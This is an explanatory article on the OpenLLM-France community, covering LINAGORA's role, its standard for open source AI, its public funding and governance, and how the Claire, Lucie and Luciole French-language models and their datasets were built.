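# OpenLLM-France: the open community for French-language large language models

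## How OpenLLM-France began and what it means by open

OpenLLM-France is a French community of researchers, companies and individuals who build large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They want the models to work well in French, and the data, code and finished models to be open to the public. The software company LINAGORA launched the community in June 2023. Members meet mainly on a server on the chat service Discord, renamed OpenLLM Europe in February 2024. Later that year, a publicly funded research consortium called OpenLLM France, without the hyphen, grew out of the community. These efforts have so far produced three families of models: Claire, Lucie and Luciole.

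Alexandre Zapolsky and Michel-Marie Maudet had founded LINAGORA in 2000 to make a living from free software, meaning programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The company has about 200 employees and is based in Issy-les-Moulineaux, just outside Paris. In a press release for a trade fair, LINAGORA (2023) said its mission was to preserve the technological independence of its customers and the digital sovereignty of states, France and Europe in particular. Sovereignty, a word the community uses in nearly everything it writes, roughly means not having to rely on American or Chinese suppliers. LINAGORA sells Twake Workplace, an alternative to American office suites, and maintains open source software for large organisations. By 2023 it had also spent almost ten years on speech technology, including LinTO, a platform that records and transcribes meetings, so it already had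 language researchers on staff. It also had a commercial interest in the community's models, because it was offering customers AI services built on them.

Maudet, who runs the company, started the community. His speaker profile for the Debian free-software project's 2025 conference, DebConf's *Michel-Marie MAUDET*, gives the aim as a "French, sovereign, and truly Open Source" model. Understanding why "truly" is contentious requires a few definitions.

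A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, and it writes by predicting one token after another. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. In *OpenLLM France*, the LINAGORA researcher Julie Hunter (2025) split the word *chocolaterie* into ch, ocol, ater and ie. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, uses general text and produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not learned to follow requests. Further training on examples of requests and answers turns it into an instruct model, which is closer to what most people mean by a chatbot. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a bit further for a particular job, but the weights alone don't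 reveal what text it was trained on.

### Too little French, and no way to check

One reason for founding the community was the small share of French in the data used to train language models. In *Paving the way to sovereign and open source AI*, a talk at FOSDEM, Maudet (2024) showed that French made up 0.16% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2, and German 0.17%. Meta released Llama 2 a month after the community began, so the figure illustrates the complaint but can't have prompted it. Maudet added that Europe had produced fewer than 8% of the world's larger language models since 2018.

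Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* that a model trained on little French has probably also learned little about French-speaking cultures. When asked about history, religion or cooking, it is more likely to give an answer that suits the language it mostly learned from. Outsiders can't really tell how bad the imbalance still is. Hunter said in 2025 that it was improving, but noted that developers publish very few details on how much of their data is in each language.

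The other reason is dependence. By 2023 many companies offered weights for download, so a French team could have fine-tuned an American model on French. Hunter argues that fine-tuning can't solve every problem. The new model inherits the base model's biases and the lack of information about its data. Researchers can study only the last steps of training, and the know-how for the expensive first stage stays with the few companies that can afford it. Gouvert and colleagues also state a political goal of making Europe less dependent on American and Chinese actors.

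Other projects had built language models entirely in the open before OpenLLM-France. Gouvert and colleagues credit BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries, with inspiring every open project since. BigScience trained its BLOOM models on Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer that OpenLLM-France would later use, and openly distributed its training dataset and scripts along with the weights. Other groups followed, notably EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, but their datasets were heavily English. No project of this sort had yet centred on French.

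### Three conditions

The community's test for open source AI has three parts. Maudet set them out at FOSDEM, and his DebConf profile repeats them almost word for word:

- Open source code: the code of the model and of the pretraining tool must carry a licence that meets the rules of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open source software.
- Open model: neither the licence nor the user agreement may limit who uses the model or what they use it for.
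- Open training datasets: the public must have access to all of the training data, in a form that lets others look into the model's biases and train it again.

Suppose a model keeps giving American answers to questions about French law. If the data are public, a researcher can check whether they include French statutes. If the code is public too, she can see whether a filter removed them, restore them and retrain the model. The licence lets her sell the result, or give it to a school, without asking permission. Searching a dataset takes fairly little computing, whereas Maudet's slides give a budget of 200,000 hours of processor time for pretraining Lucie, a model of modest size. Most people could inspect a model's data and code themselves but would need someone else to retrain it.

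The wording has varied a little. In its short statement of purpose on the code-sharing site GitHub, OpenLLM France asks for "documented algorithms", which is weaker than asking for code under an open source licence. In the 2025 version, Hunter asks for complete transparency of training methods and for training data under an open licence. The change to openly licensed data matters because a text can be publicly available on the web without anyone having the right to copy it. In all the versions, the data themselves must be public.

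Most models that people call open fail on this point. A recent French example is Olala, which OVHai, a subsidiary of the cloud company OVH, released on 19 November 2026. According to gUI (2026), *'gégé' teste pour vous Olala, le LLM de OVH*, a user's post on the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose. Olala therefore meets the licence condition, but it fails the conditions on data and code because OVHai published neither the training data nor the training program. Someone who wanted to know why Olala gets a fact about France wrong could only prompt it and guess at the cause.

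A model like this is usually called "open weights", and in 2024 Maudet devoted an entire slide to the point that open weights are not the same as open source. *Open source ou open weights* (Belfiore, 2026) found that publishers who put only their weights online still often describe them as open source.

### The Open Source AI Definition

Maudet offered the three conditions as a contribution to the definition of open source AI that the Open Source Initiative was then drafting. He told the FOSDEM audience that he was one of the outside experts helping with it. Version 1.0, which appeared later in 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the code, the weights and what the Initiative calls "Data Information", so that people can modify the system.

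Data Information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any that cannot be shared, and say where they came from and how they were selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list the data available publicly or from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to find them. The text of the definition does not require the developer to publish any dataset.

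The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics, sorts training data into four classes: open, public, obtainable and unshareable. It says that developers must share open data, meaning data that anyone may copy and reshare, which is more than the text of the definition itself requires. Even under this stronger requirement, a developer can train on data from the other three classes and describe them instead of publishing them.

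The community's standard is clearly stricter on data. Suppose a model learned partly from a newspaper archive that its developer bought from the publisher. If the developer releases the weights and all the code, describes the archive fully and says where to buy it, the model can satisfy the Open Source AI Definition but not OpenLLM-France's standard. On documentation the reverse is more or less true, because the Open Source Initiative sets requirements for filtering code and labelling procedures, which the three conditions don't mention. The licence requirements are similar, and they can rule a model out. When volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source AI Definition, they judged that BLOOM, the forerunner that OpenLLM-France admires, would probably pass only if BigScience changed its legal terms.

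People at LINAGORA disagree about which standard is right. Jean-Pierre Lorré, who leads its AI research team, also took part in the drafting and assessed BLOOM, Falcon and Mistral against an early version. In the Open Source Initiative's *Jean-Pierre Lorre*, an interview about the process, he recalls that his side first considered published data indispensable. They saw a model as a work derived from its data, so a ban on commercial use of the data would also apply to the model. During the discussions they came to see this condition as "very restrictive", and by the time of the interview he considered the draft's requirement for detailed information sufficient, though he admitted that it looks hard to meet without handing over the datasets. The Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* lists him, with LINAGORA, among the definition's supporters. In 2025 his colleague Hunter still called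 open training data an essential condition.

### Should the data have to be public?

Lorré's change of mind is understandable, because there are serious arguments against making developers publish their training data. The most obvious problem is copyright. According to All Things Open, exceptions in European law allow developers to train on protected text but not to redistribute it. Even old books can be a problem, since a book may be in the public domain in one country but not in another. If all data had to be public, open developers could use only text they can legally reshare, while their closed competitors train on far more. The Open Source Initiative thinks open source AI would then shrink to a tiny niche.

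The strict rule also conflicts with privacy. Hospitals cannot publish their patients' records, so no model trained on them could count as open source. OSPO Alliance (2025) quotes the Free Software Foundation as saying that it would call such a system nonfree, though using it "could be ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another American campaign group, said he didn't yet know whether respect for users' rights requires public training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

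Developers who publish their training data also take on more legal risk. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* observes that closed developers have probably trained on the same legally doubtful text as open ones, but that this is much harder and more expensive to prove.

Some critics find even the Open Source Initiative's definition too strict because it requires too much code. OSPO Alliance reports their argument that nobody needs the training or data-processing code to build on a model, with the thousands of modified versions of Llama as proof. This seems right about modification, but it doesn't address Hunter's complaint about inspection, since the makers of those versions cannot examine the early training of the base model they used.

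OpenLLM France explains on the consortium's website that it republishes its datasets in the form used for training so that others can audit both the data and the models. It accepts that its approach to data may hurt performance, but holds that the long-term benefits of sharing "far outweigh the trade-offs".

This answers the privacy objection reasonably well, if only because a general model for French doesn't need hospital files. The Open Source Initiative had to define openness for every kind of AI, including medical systems, while OpenLLM-France was choosing rules only for its own models. The Open Source Initiative also says explicitly that others may ask for more than it does.

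The shortage of text is harder to dismiss. Maudet was optimistic about it in 2024, arguing that a small, well-chosen corpus is better than a large, uncontrolled one and gives compact models that are cheaper to run. Experience has tended to contradict the strong form of this idea. Gouvert and colleagues first planned to use only clean, well-known sources such as Wikipedia, but relaxed the rule when they could not get enough quantity or variety without general web pages. Hunter reported in 2025 that keeping only text with suitable licences, or only trusted sites, severely reduces the supply. Her team's best selection of French came to about 500 billion tokens from the web and 225 billion from elsewhere, nearly all of the latter machine-read from scanned pages. The newest models train on 5 trillion tokens, about 30% of them French, or roughly twice the French text the team had found.

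Some of that gap exists because there is less good French text than English text online, whatever the licence. So it's hard to say how much the commitment to openness itself reduces performance, and OpenLLM-France gives no figure. Measuring this cleanly would require training the same model twice, once with the text that the team may not republish and once without it.

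## Who takes part, who pays and who decides, in France and in OpenLLM Europe

Training a large language model even once takes a paid team and weeks on a supercomputer, and a community on Discord does not provide either. LINAGORA's staff do most of the work on the models, and the French state provides money and computing time. The open community has a much smaller visible role in building them than its name suggests.

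### The community on Discord

Anyone can join the community through a public link to its Discord server. In Motherbase's company directory entry *OpenLLM*, the community describes itself as bringing together more than 300 organisations, including public research laboratories, potential data suppliers, technology companies and organisations with a use for a French model. The plan was first to ask members what they wanted from language models and what they had learned from their own trials. Members would then work out together which technical problems stood in the way of a French base model.

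Membership grew quickly. Before the FOSDEM conference of February 2024, Maudet, in *From OpenLLM-France to OpenLLM-Europe*, counted more than 360 individuals and companies. On stage on 4 February, he spoke of over 450 active members. *From OpenLLM France to OpenLLM Europe* (Maudet, 2024), an abstract for another conference that June, repeated the figure of 450 and added that 22% of members came from academic research and nearly 40% were users of AI or companies specialising in it. By 13 March 2025, the community had more than 1,100 members on Discord, 40 developers on GitHub and more than 100 members on Hugging Face, where it publishes its models and datasets, according to Lorré (2025) in *Lucie 7B*.

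These counts are hard to compare because some cover organisations, some mix individuals with companies, and Maudet did not explain what makes a member "active". A Discord total is also a poor measure of work, because it includes everyone who joined and hasn't left, even someone who read one announcement in 2023 and never came back.

The Discord has 1,100 members, but the 40 developers on GitHub are a better guide to how many people write code. They equal less than 4% of the Discord membership, and a low share of coders is normal for open source software. The GitHub figure doesn't show how much each developer contributed or how many work for LINAGORA. Members who don't code can help in other ways, for instance by pointing out a useful archive.

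### The consortium and its grant

The money came through France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan. One of its calls for projects, "Digital commons for generative artificial intelligence", closed on 24 October 2023, about four months after LINAGORA launched the community. A later France 2030 call, *Accélérer l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle générative dans l'économie* (2024), described the digital commons the state had meant as shared building blocks from which others could develop products and services. They included training and test datasets drawn from France's national heritage, large pretrained models, versions adapted to particular uses, and evaluation tools. A general model spreads the cost of pretraining over everything people later build on it.

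OpenLLM France was one of the winners. The project ran from 1 September 2024 to August 2026, with funding from Bpifrance, the public investment bank that manages such calls for the state. Lorré put the sum at €10.5 million over two years, but didn't specify whether this was the grant alone or the whole budget, including any money from the partners. The difference could be large, since grants of this kind usually cover only part of a company's costs. The partners do not seem to have published how they divided the money.

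The consortium held its kick-off meeting on 21 January 2025, almost five months into the term. The paper on Lucie, the community's first model trained from scratch, is dated the same month. The consortium's joint work therefore contributed little to Lucie, and the later Luciole models are a better test of that work.

The consortium's task went beyond pretraining. According to Lorré, it was to develop models that handle both speech and text, mainly for education. LINAGORA lists the nine official partners in *AI First !*, a page about its AI services. The paper on Lucie and the documentation of Luciole-8B, the middle-sized Luciole model, indicate some of what each partner has done.

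| Partner | What it is | Visible part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| LINAGORA | Software company | Built Luciole-8B; supplied most of Lucie's named authors |
| LORIA | Computer science laboratory in Nancy | Two authors of the Lucie paper; advice on Luciole-8B |
| CEA | Public research body for nuclear and other energy, also active in computing | One author of the Lucie paper; advice on Luciole-8B; research on AI in schools |
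| CNRS IDRIS | National computing centre | Runs the Jean Zay supercomputer; technical support and advice |
| Opsci | Research and data company | Advice on Luciole-8B |
| Talkr | Conversational AI company | No named credit on either model |
| LIX | Computer science laboratory of the École Polytechnique | No named credit on either model |
| Class'Code | Association for computing education | No named credit on either model |
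| Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne | University | No named credit on either model |

The four partners without a credit may well have worked on something other than pretraining. OpenLLM France's research topics also include speech, the analysis of tables and graphs, and work with teachers, which would suit Talkr and Class'Code. Twelve associate partners support the nine official ones.

Work such as CEA's research on schools would not appear in an author list for a base model. ai-phi's *LLMs for French Secondary Education* (2026), which announces a talk by the CEA philosopher Thomas Souverain, gives the consortium's goal as a frugal, open model for French secondary schools. Souverain works on watermarking, which builds a hidden statistical pattern into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. A school could use it to check whether a pupil had handed in an essay written by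 the model, but a pupil could get around it by using a chatbot without the watermark. He also studies whether people can manipulate an educational model with inputs designed to make it misbehave.

The funding term ended in August 2026, and OpenLLM France has announced no successor project on its site. A new grant for pretraining might be hard to get, because the state's priorities have moved towards applications. In its April 2024 call, France 2030 gave priority to specialised data, adapted models and the software around them. Applicants could still develop general datasets and pretrained models, but public aid would not cover that work. *Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a funding scheme that follows on from both calls, emphasises faster-moving areas such as autonomous agents and robotics. A consortium seeking to train another French base model would probably have to present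 it as a step towards another goal.

### Free time on a supercomputer

The other large public contribution is computing time. GENCI, the public body that equips France's national supercomputing centres, gives researchers at universities and companies free use of them. According to GENCI (2024), applicants must be doing open research and must publish the results when the allocation ends, normally after a year.

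Applicants use one national website, and the procedure depends on how much computing time they request. GENCI grants small projects "dynamic access" within days. Larger projects need "regular access", and GENCI has their scientific and technical case reviewed in one of two rounds a year. IDCS's *GENCI national clusters*, a guide for researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, gives the threshold as 50,000 standardised hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains language models. One hour on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, counts as two standardised hours.

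OpenLLM-France needs far more computing time than quick access allows. Its *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* reports 237,036 hours on the newer H100 chip for that model alone. If an H100 hour counts for at least as much as an A100 hour, the run used more than nine times that limit. Lucie took about 500,000 H100 hours, which GENCI awarded as a "Grand Challenge", its name for a few very demanding projects that try out new equipment. At an assumed rental price of €2 per chip per hour, the two runs together would have cost about €1.5 million.

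The obligation to publish is little burden to OpenLLM-France, which intended to publish anyway. A company that wanted to keep its methods secret would have to pay for its own chips. The arrangement also gives GENCI influence over what the community can do, because members need either an allocation or a rich sponsor to train any model they agree on.

### Who decides

OpenLLM-France does not seem to have a public charter. Its site sets out principles for data, weights and code, but describes no steering committee, elections or procedure for choosing the next model. At FOSDEM, Maudet showed a slide titled "Our code of conduct", but it listed the three conditions for open source AI, which apply to models rather than members. The nine partners presumably signed an agreement, as members of publicly funded consortia normally do, but it would bind the partners and give people on Discord no vote.

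Without written rules, the best evidence of who decides is who runs the infrastructure and who does the work. LINAGORA's own server hosts Luciole-8B's intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. The OpenLLM page, which presents the European community, is on the web domain of Twake, LINAGORA's office software. Motherbase lists the community at 37 rue Pierre Poli in Issy-les-Moulineaux, the address Maudet gave for LINAGORA at the end of his slides. None of this is suspicious, since somebody has to pay for servers, but it means LINAGORA could carry on without the community far more easily than the community could without LINAGORA.

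Gouvert and colleagues list eight named authors for Lucie, five from LINAGORA, two from LORIA and one from CEA, followed by "OpenLLM-France community" as a collective author. For Luciole-8B, OpenLLM-France names eight creators, all from LINAGORA. It thanks people from Opsci, IDRIS, LORIA and CEA for their input, and the community, "whose members have helped in diverse ways". The named builders therefore came from fewer organisations after the nine-partner consortium began.

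A model card is an informal document, and LINAGORA's partners may appear as authors on the scientific paper that the team has promised. The partners may also have divided the work, with LINAGORA taking pretraining. Either way, a small team at one company seems to have made the main choices about Luciole-8B's data and design.

There are good reasons to work like that. A training run can occupy 256 expensive chips for weeks, and when something goes wrong, a few people with authority must quickly decide whether to stop it. Volunteers who contribute when they have time can't easily do this. Bpifrance and GENCI also need an organisation that is accountable for the money and the machine time. LINAGORA also gives the results away, so a critic can copy Luciole's data, change them and train a different model.

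In ordinary open source software, this right to copy a project and develop it separately, called forking, is a strong check on a dominant company. It's weaker here because pretraining a model takes so much computing power. A programmer who disagrees with the direction of a text editor can build her own version on a laptop. A dissatisfied member of OpenLLM-France would need a few hundred thousand GPU hours to repeat Luciole's pretraining, since fine-tuning would leave most of the original decisions in place. Because fewer people can fork a model, it matters more who gets a say before training starts.

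The word "community" therefore deserves some scrutiny. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) attributes the model to "the OpenLLM-France community led by LINAGORA", which is fair because it names the leader. *LUCIE Unveiled*, a trade-fair programme entry from Open Source Experience, credits Lucie to the "OpenLLM Europe community" and to no company. OpenLLM goes further and describes a consortium that "brings together an ecosystem of over 500 members", which merges the nine partners with everyone on the chat server. A reader could easily mistake this for a collaboration on the scale of BigScience.

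The worry is about both credit and interests. LINAGORA has a commercial stake in the models and advertises itself in *AI First !* as the founder of OpenLLM France. A wide community makes its products look like a shared national effort, which appeals to customers who care about sovereignty. But some contributors don't appear in author lists, and parts of the work are open to outsiders. For example, OpenLLM-France invites people to help filter Luciole's training data, which is important work that doesn't need a supercomputer.

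On balance, "community" is a reasonable name for the forum, but it is misleading as a description of who built the models. LINAGORA built them with public money and some academic partners. It could easily settle most of the doubt by publishing a list of outside contributions and a short account of how it chooses what to train.

### From OpenLLM France to OpenLLM Europe

Maudet announced the European version at the end of his FOSDEM talk in Brussels on 4 February 2024. He argued that Europe already had the skills and chips to build its own models, and that several national projects were trying to do so. He said the French Discord server would so become OpenLLM Europe, with a channel for each European language, and that its six months of discussions in French would stay available. He asked anyone willing to help manage the community to get in touch.

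In June 2024, Maudet described the purpose as building partnerships among national projects, each making open models in its own country's language. OpenLLM states a bigger ambition, to build "the first multimodal multilingual European model" with partners from across Europe. Volunteers and a chat server are enough to put national teams in touch, but a model for all of Europe would require a larger budget than OpenLLM France's.

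The results so far are modest. The main one is a list of open language models for the 24 official languages of the European Union, which the community compiled in response to a European call for projects. A team that wants to build a Slovenian assistant can use the list to see whether anyone has already trained a suitable base model, and others can add projects that the compilers missed. In 2024 the GitHub page of OpenLLM Europe had two repositories, of which this list was the main one, and showed no public members.

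OpenLLM Europe does not appear to have released a dataset or model. In March 2025 Lorré still called the Discord server OpenLLM-Europe, but the team publishes Lucie and Luciole under the name OpenLLM-France, and the consortium's funding is French. The February 2024 change seems to have widened the discussion without creating a second organisation that builds models.

### ALT-EDIC and OpenEuroLLM

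The call that prompted the list concerned ALT-EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies. An EDIC, or European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, is a legal form that lets EU countries run digital projects together. ALT-EDIC has 18 member states and seven observers, and France has led it since 2024. It collects and organises language data so that developers can train and test models in every European language. OpenLLM lists the alliance as a partner.

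LINAGORA has a say in ALT-EDIC's strategy but no announced share of the work or money in the four EU projects the alliance had won when it opened in March 2025. According to the French culture ministry's *Inauguration de l'Alliance pour les technologies des langues ALT-EDIC*, those projects are worth €88 million and involve more than 60 partners. The 15 French partners include CEA, GENCI and the CNRS, which runs IDRIS, but not LINAGORA. LINAGORA and Talkr did join the alliance's industrial consortium, a group of 38 companies that takes part in the alliance's governance and represents the needs of business.

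OpenEuroLLM, one of the four, is easy to confuse with OpenLLM Europe. Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, which aims to build a family of models covering all the official EU languages. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, the project promises open data, documentation, code and evaluation metrics. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* put the budget at €37.4 million and the membership at 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. The EU provides €20.65 million of the budget, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. The total is about three and a half times the figure Lorré gave for OpenLLM France.

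OpenEuroLLM is a funded project with a fixed list of members, while OpenLLM Europe is a chat community that anyone can join. The official list of OpenEuroLLM participants includes the French AI company LightOn but not LINAGORA. It also includes ALT-EDIC, so LINAGORA is indirectly connected through that alliance's industrial consortium, but it has no visible part in making the models.

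## How the Claire, Lucie and Luciole datasets and models were made

LINAGORA's researchers released Claire, OpenLLM-France's first model, in October 2023, four months after the community began. They could work that fast because they started from two existing base models, Falcon-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, and continued pretraining them on French conversation. The "7B" means about seven billion weights.

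### Claire: French conversation on a borrowed base

Conversation was a natural choice of training data for a company that transcribes meetings. People hesitate, restart their sentences and say "euh", and a model trained mostly on written text has few examples of this to learn from. In *Claire*, Louradour, Hunter and colleagues (2024) also wanted to see whether more French training would improve a model's French. When they gave Mistral-7B the start of a sentence about making bœuf bourguignon, it wrote a few words of French, switched to English and credited the advice to Julia Child, an American television cook whom few people in France know.

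*The Claire French Dialogue Dataset* (Hunter, Louradour and colleagues, 2023) brings together about 160 million words of training data from 24 existing collections. These include stage plays and transcripts that linguists made for their own research, such as calls to a university reception desk in Brittany. But 135 million of the words come from debates in the National Assembly, and a model trained on the collection unchanged would have learned the style of parliamentary debate. The team therefore changed how often each kind of text appeared in training. Parliamentary debates make up 84% of the words but only 35% of the training samples, while interviews make up 4% of the words and 29% of the samples. By those figures, a line from an interview was about 17 times as likely to appear in training as a line from a debate.

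The team trained Claire with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust them. This takes less computation and makes the model less likely to forget what it had already learned. OpenLLM-France's *Claire-7B-0.1*, the model card for the Falcon version, reports about 50 hours of training on a single A100 chip. At FOSDEM, Maudet gave 1,000 GPU hours and 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but that would mean an average of 25 watts, which is implausibly low for such a powerful chip. Louradour and colleagues report the same electricity for 50 hours, or a much more plausible 500 watts.

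Claire picked up the conversational style. When asked where to find ceps, it wrote a lively dialogue in which one speaker is both a man and a mushroom.

Claire could not have met the community's three conditions, because most of its knowledge comes from the original pretraining of Falcon or Mistral, and LINAGORA didn't have that data to publish. Hunter and colleagues published the whole dialogue dataset in the form they used for training, so outsiders can search that part. But the Technology Innovation Institute has released only part of Falcon's data, and Mistral AI has released none of its own. The *Claire* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, an academic database of how open AI models are, describes the base model's data only as "Based on Falcon".

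LINAGORA restricted the Claire models to non-commercial use because many of the linguists had shared their transcripts on those terms. It then trained other versions on only the texts that allow commercial use, and released them under the Apache 2.0 licence. These versions met the licence condition but were still built on somebody else's base model. To meet all three conditions, the team had to pretrain its own model.

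### Lucie: a later and much larger model than planned

In February 2024, Maudet promised that model, Lucie, for April. He planned to train it on roughly 370 billion tokens, 140 billion of them French, using 96 chips for a total of 200,000 GPU hours. The schedule was tight, because that much training would take 87 days, and a run that began on the day of his talk would have ended on 1 May.

Lucie-7B was trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, more than eight times the planned amount. Training used 512 chips for about 500,000 GPU hours, or 550,000 by Hunter's (2024) estimate. The paper describing the model is dated January 2025, nine months after the promised release. On 512 chips, 500,000 GPU hours takes only about six weeks, so most of the delay had other causes. Much of it probably went to collecting the extra text and waiting for time on the new chips.

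### From a web page or a scan to training data

The team took Lucie's web text from existing collections, such as RedPajama from the American company Together AI. These collections draw on Common Crawl, an American non-profit's huge archive of web pages. Developers typically clean such data by removing duplicates and pages with odd line lengths or too many repeated words.

The next problem was copyright. EU law lets people copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the owner has appropriately opted out. Publishers often opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. Lucie's developers used these files to identify and remove pages from sites that had opted out.

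Hunter calls this method imperfect, partly because of timing. If a newspaper opted out in 2024, Common Crawl may still hold copies of its articles from 2020. She leaves open whether developers should apply the opt-out to old copies too, and how that would affect open source projects. The question is harder for open projects than for closed developers because deleting an article from an open dataset doesn't remove it from the copies that other people have already downloaded.

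Lucie's more unusual French text comes from scanned books and newspapers, many of them from Gallica, the digital collection of the French national library. Software converts the scans to text, sometimes very badly. *Building Open Source Language Models* (Hunter, 2024) shows what looks like a nineteenth-century table of stock prices that came out as a jumble of digits, stray letters and punctuation. A model trained on thousands of pages like this would learn to write nonsense.

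To find the bad scans, the team measured the perplexity of the text and discarded text that scored too high. A small language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of those probabilities. If each token gets a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. On garbled text, the probability might be 1 in 10,000, which gives a perplexity of 10,000.

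This works well on mangled stock tables, but a high score only means that the small model gave the text a low probability, which can also happen with old spelling, dialect or a long list of names. The filter has probably removed some good heritage text as well.

The remaining text went through a tokenizer, the program that cuts it into tokens. A tokenizer built mostly from English tends to cut French words into more pieces than necessary. If this gives a French article 20% more tokens, training or running the model on it takes about 20% more computation. The team therefore built its own tokenizer, balancing French, English, German, Spanish, Italian and computer code.

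The Lucie Training Dataset contains more French than any other language. The team weighted its sources so that French and English each made up about 33% of the training tokens. The rest was mainly code and the three other languages. Training covered the dataset's roughly 2.3 trillion tokens about 1.3 times on average, with some sources repeated more than others.

Nearly all of Lucie's training happened in the first phase, which used 3.1 trillion tokens of text in stretches of up to 4,096 tokens. A short second phase used stretches of 32,000 tokens so that Lucie could handle long documents. Developers usually leave long stretches until late in training because they take more computing per token. In the last phase, the team trained the model on a small amount of high-quality text while gradually reducing the learning rate, the size of the correction applied to the model after each batch of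 text. This phase was meant to end training on good examples and stabilize the model.

### Luciole: more text, but French runs short

The Luciole models have 1, 8 and 23 billion weights. Hunter recommends the 8B for long documents and the 23B for tasks that need more reasoning or answers based on retrieved documents. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base*, the 1B took about 42,000 GPU hours, less than a fifth of the 8B's total.

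The models were trained on about 5 trillion tokens. English makes up 41.9% and French 30.4%, whereas Lucie had an even balance of the two, though the amount of French rose from about 1 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion. Portuguese, Dutch and Arabic are new. Another 0.4%, or about 20 billion tokens, covers regional languages and creoles, including Breton, Occitan, Corsican and Tahitian.

The model was again trained in phases, first on a broad mix, then on better text with more mathematics and code, and finally on some instructions and worked reasoning. On the 8B's model card, OpenLLM-France gives the lengths of these phases as 3.5, 1 and 0.5 trillion tokens in the text, but 3, 1.5 and 0.5 trillion in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because it also lists 732,965,888 samples for the first phase, which come to 3 trillion tokens at 4,096 tokens each. The numbering of the saved checkpoints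 fits this too.

Good French text was scarce. If the team used only the 725 billion tokens of it that Hunter had counted, Luciole was trained on each token about twice on average. That is tolerable, but a run of 15 trillion tokens with the same share of French would repeat each one about six times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. In 2025 Hunter found it difficult to imagine a very long training run with a significant proportion of French.

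Older books add more text, but OpenLLM-France warns that they carry the prejudices of their time, and that these public-domain works make up much of its French text from outside the web. Government documents are cleaner and more recent, but there aren't many of them.

Luciole-8B replaces many of the attention layers of a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with Mamba layers. An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. A Mamba layer updates a fixed-size summary with each token, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Because a fixed-size summary loses details, the model keeps some attention layers, which can retrieve exact earlier passages. After a final training phase of 100 billion tokens, the model can process about 131,000 tokens at once, the length of a long novel in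 English.

Luciole-8B also trained much more efficiently than Lucie, processing about 21 million tokens per GPU hour, compared with roughly 6 million. Hunter lists several possible reasons, including the hybrid design, newer training software from Nvidia and 8-bit arithmetic. However, Luciole-8B's model card lists a 16-bit format, so it's unclear how much 8-bit arithmetic contributed.

### Teaching Luciole to answer, mostly in English

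OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes how the team trained the 8B model to follow requests. The team first trained it on 2.6 million examples with written-out reasoning, then on 2.1 million without it. They then used direct preference optimisation on 284,000 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Almost all of this material was in English, although the project is meant to correct the dominance of English. OpenLLM-France acknowledges this and plans later versions with more French. The underlying problem is a shortage of open French data. Hunter (2025), in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, explains that data for this stage are even less open and less French than data for pretraining. Paying people to write good examples is expensive, so developers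 often generate them with another language model. The new model can then pick up the other model's biases, and part of its behaviour comes from a system that may not be open. Hunter expects that building sovereign data for this stage will take time.

### Do the releases meet the three conditions?

No release before Luciole fully passes the community's own test, though Lucie comes close.

| Release | Code | Licence for the weights | Training data |
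|---|---|---|---|
| Claire | Public for LINAGORA's part only | Non-commercial, or Apache 2.0 for versions trained on less data | Dialogues public; base models' data missing or incomplete |
| Lucie-7B | Public, under AGPL v3 | Apache 2.0 | Public except for some texts, notably from Persée |
| Luciole-1B and 8B, base models | Public | Apache 2.0 | Public, according to OpenLLM-France |

Lucie's developers trained the model on texts from Persée, a French portal for digitised academic journals, but left them out of the public dataset because of copyright. Maudet's third condition requires 100% of the training data, so Lucie fails it on a strict reading. It can still satisfy the Open Source AI Definition, which accepts a good description of data that the developer can't share. Lorré presents Lucie as one of the first models to comply with that definition. The European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie*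 is favourable too, noting that the team describes almost all of the datasets in detail but does not share some of the data. The index also finds some data missing for the instruct version.

Some of the texts in Lucie's training data are licensed for non-commercial use only, but LINAGORA released the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows any use. With Claire, LINAGORA had passed the data's non-commercial restriction on to the model. The change makes sense if a model isn't legally a copy of its training data, which is still disputed. If LINAGORA is right, a company may sell a product built on Lucie's weights, but it still can't freely use the full dataset to train a commercial successor. Hunter says the team avoided non-commercial data for the new models for this reason.

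Judging by what has been released, the Luciole base models come closest to the community's ideal. OpenLLM-France links to all three sizes and the training data from its website, and the team has also published the training logs and many intermediate checkpoints. However, in July 2026 the community still listed its paper on Luciole as "coming soon". Without it, outsiders can see which data the team used but often have to guess why the team chose it.

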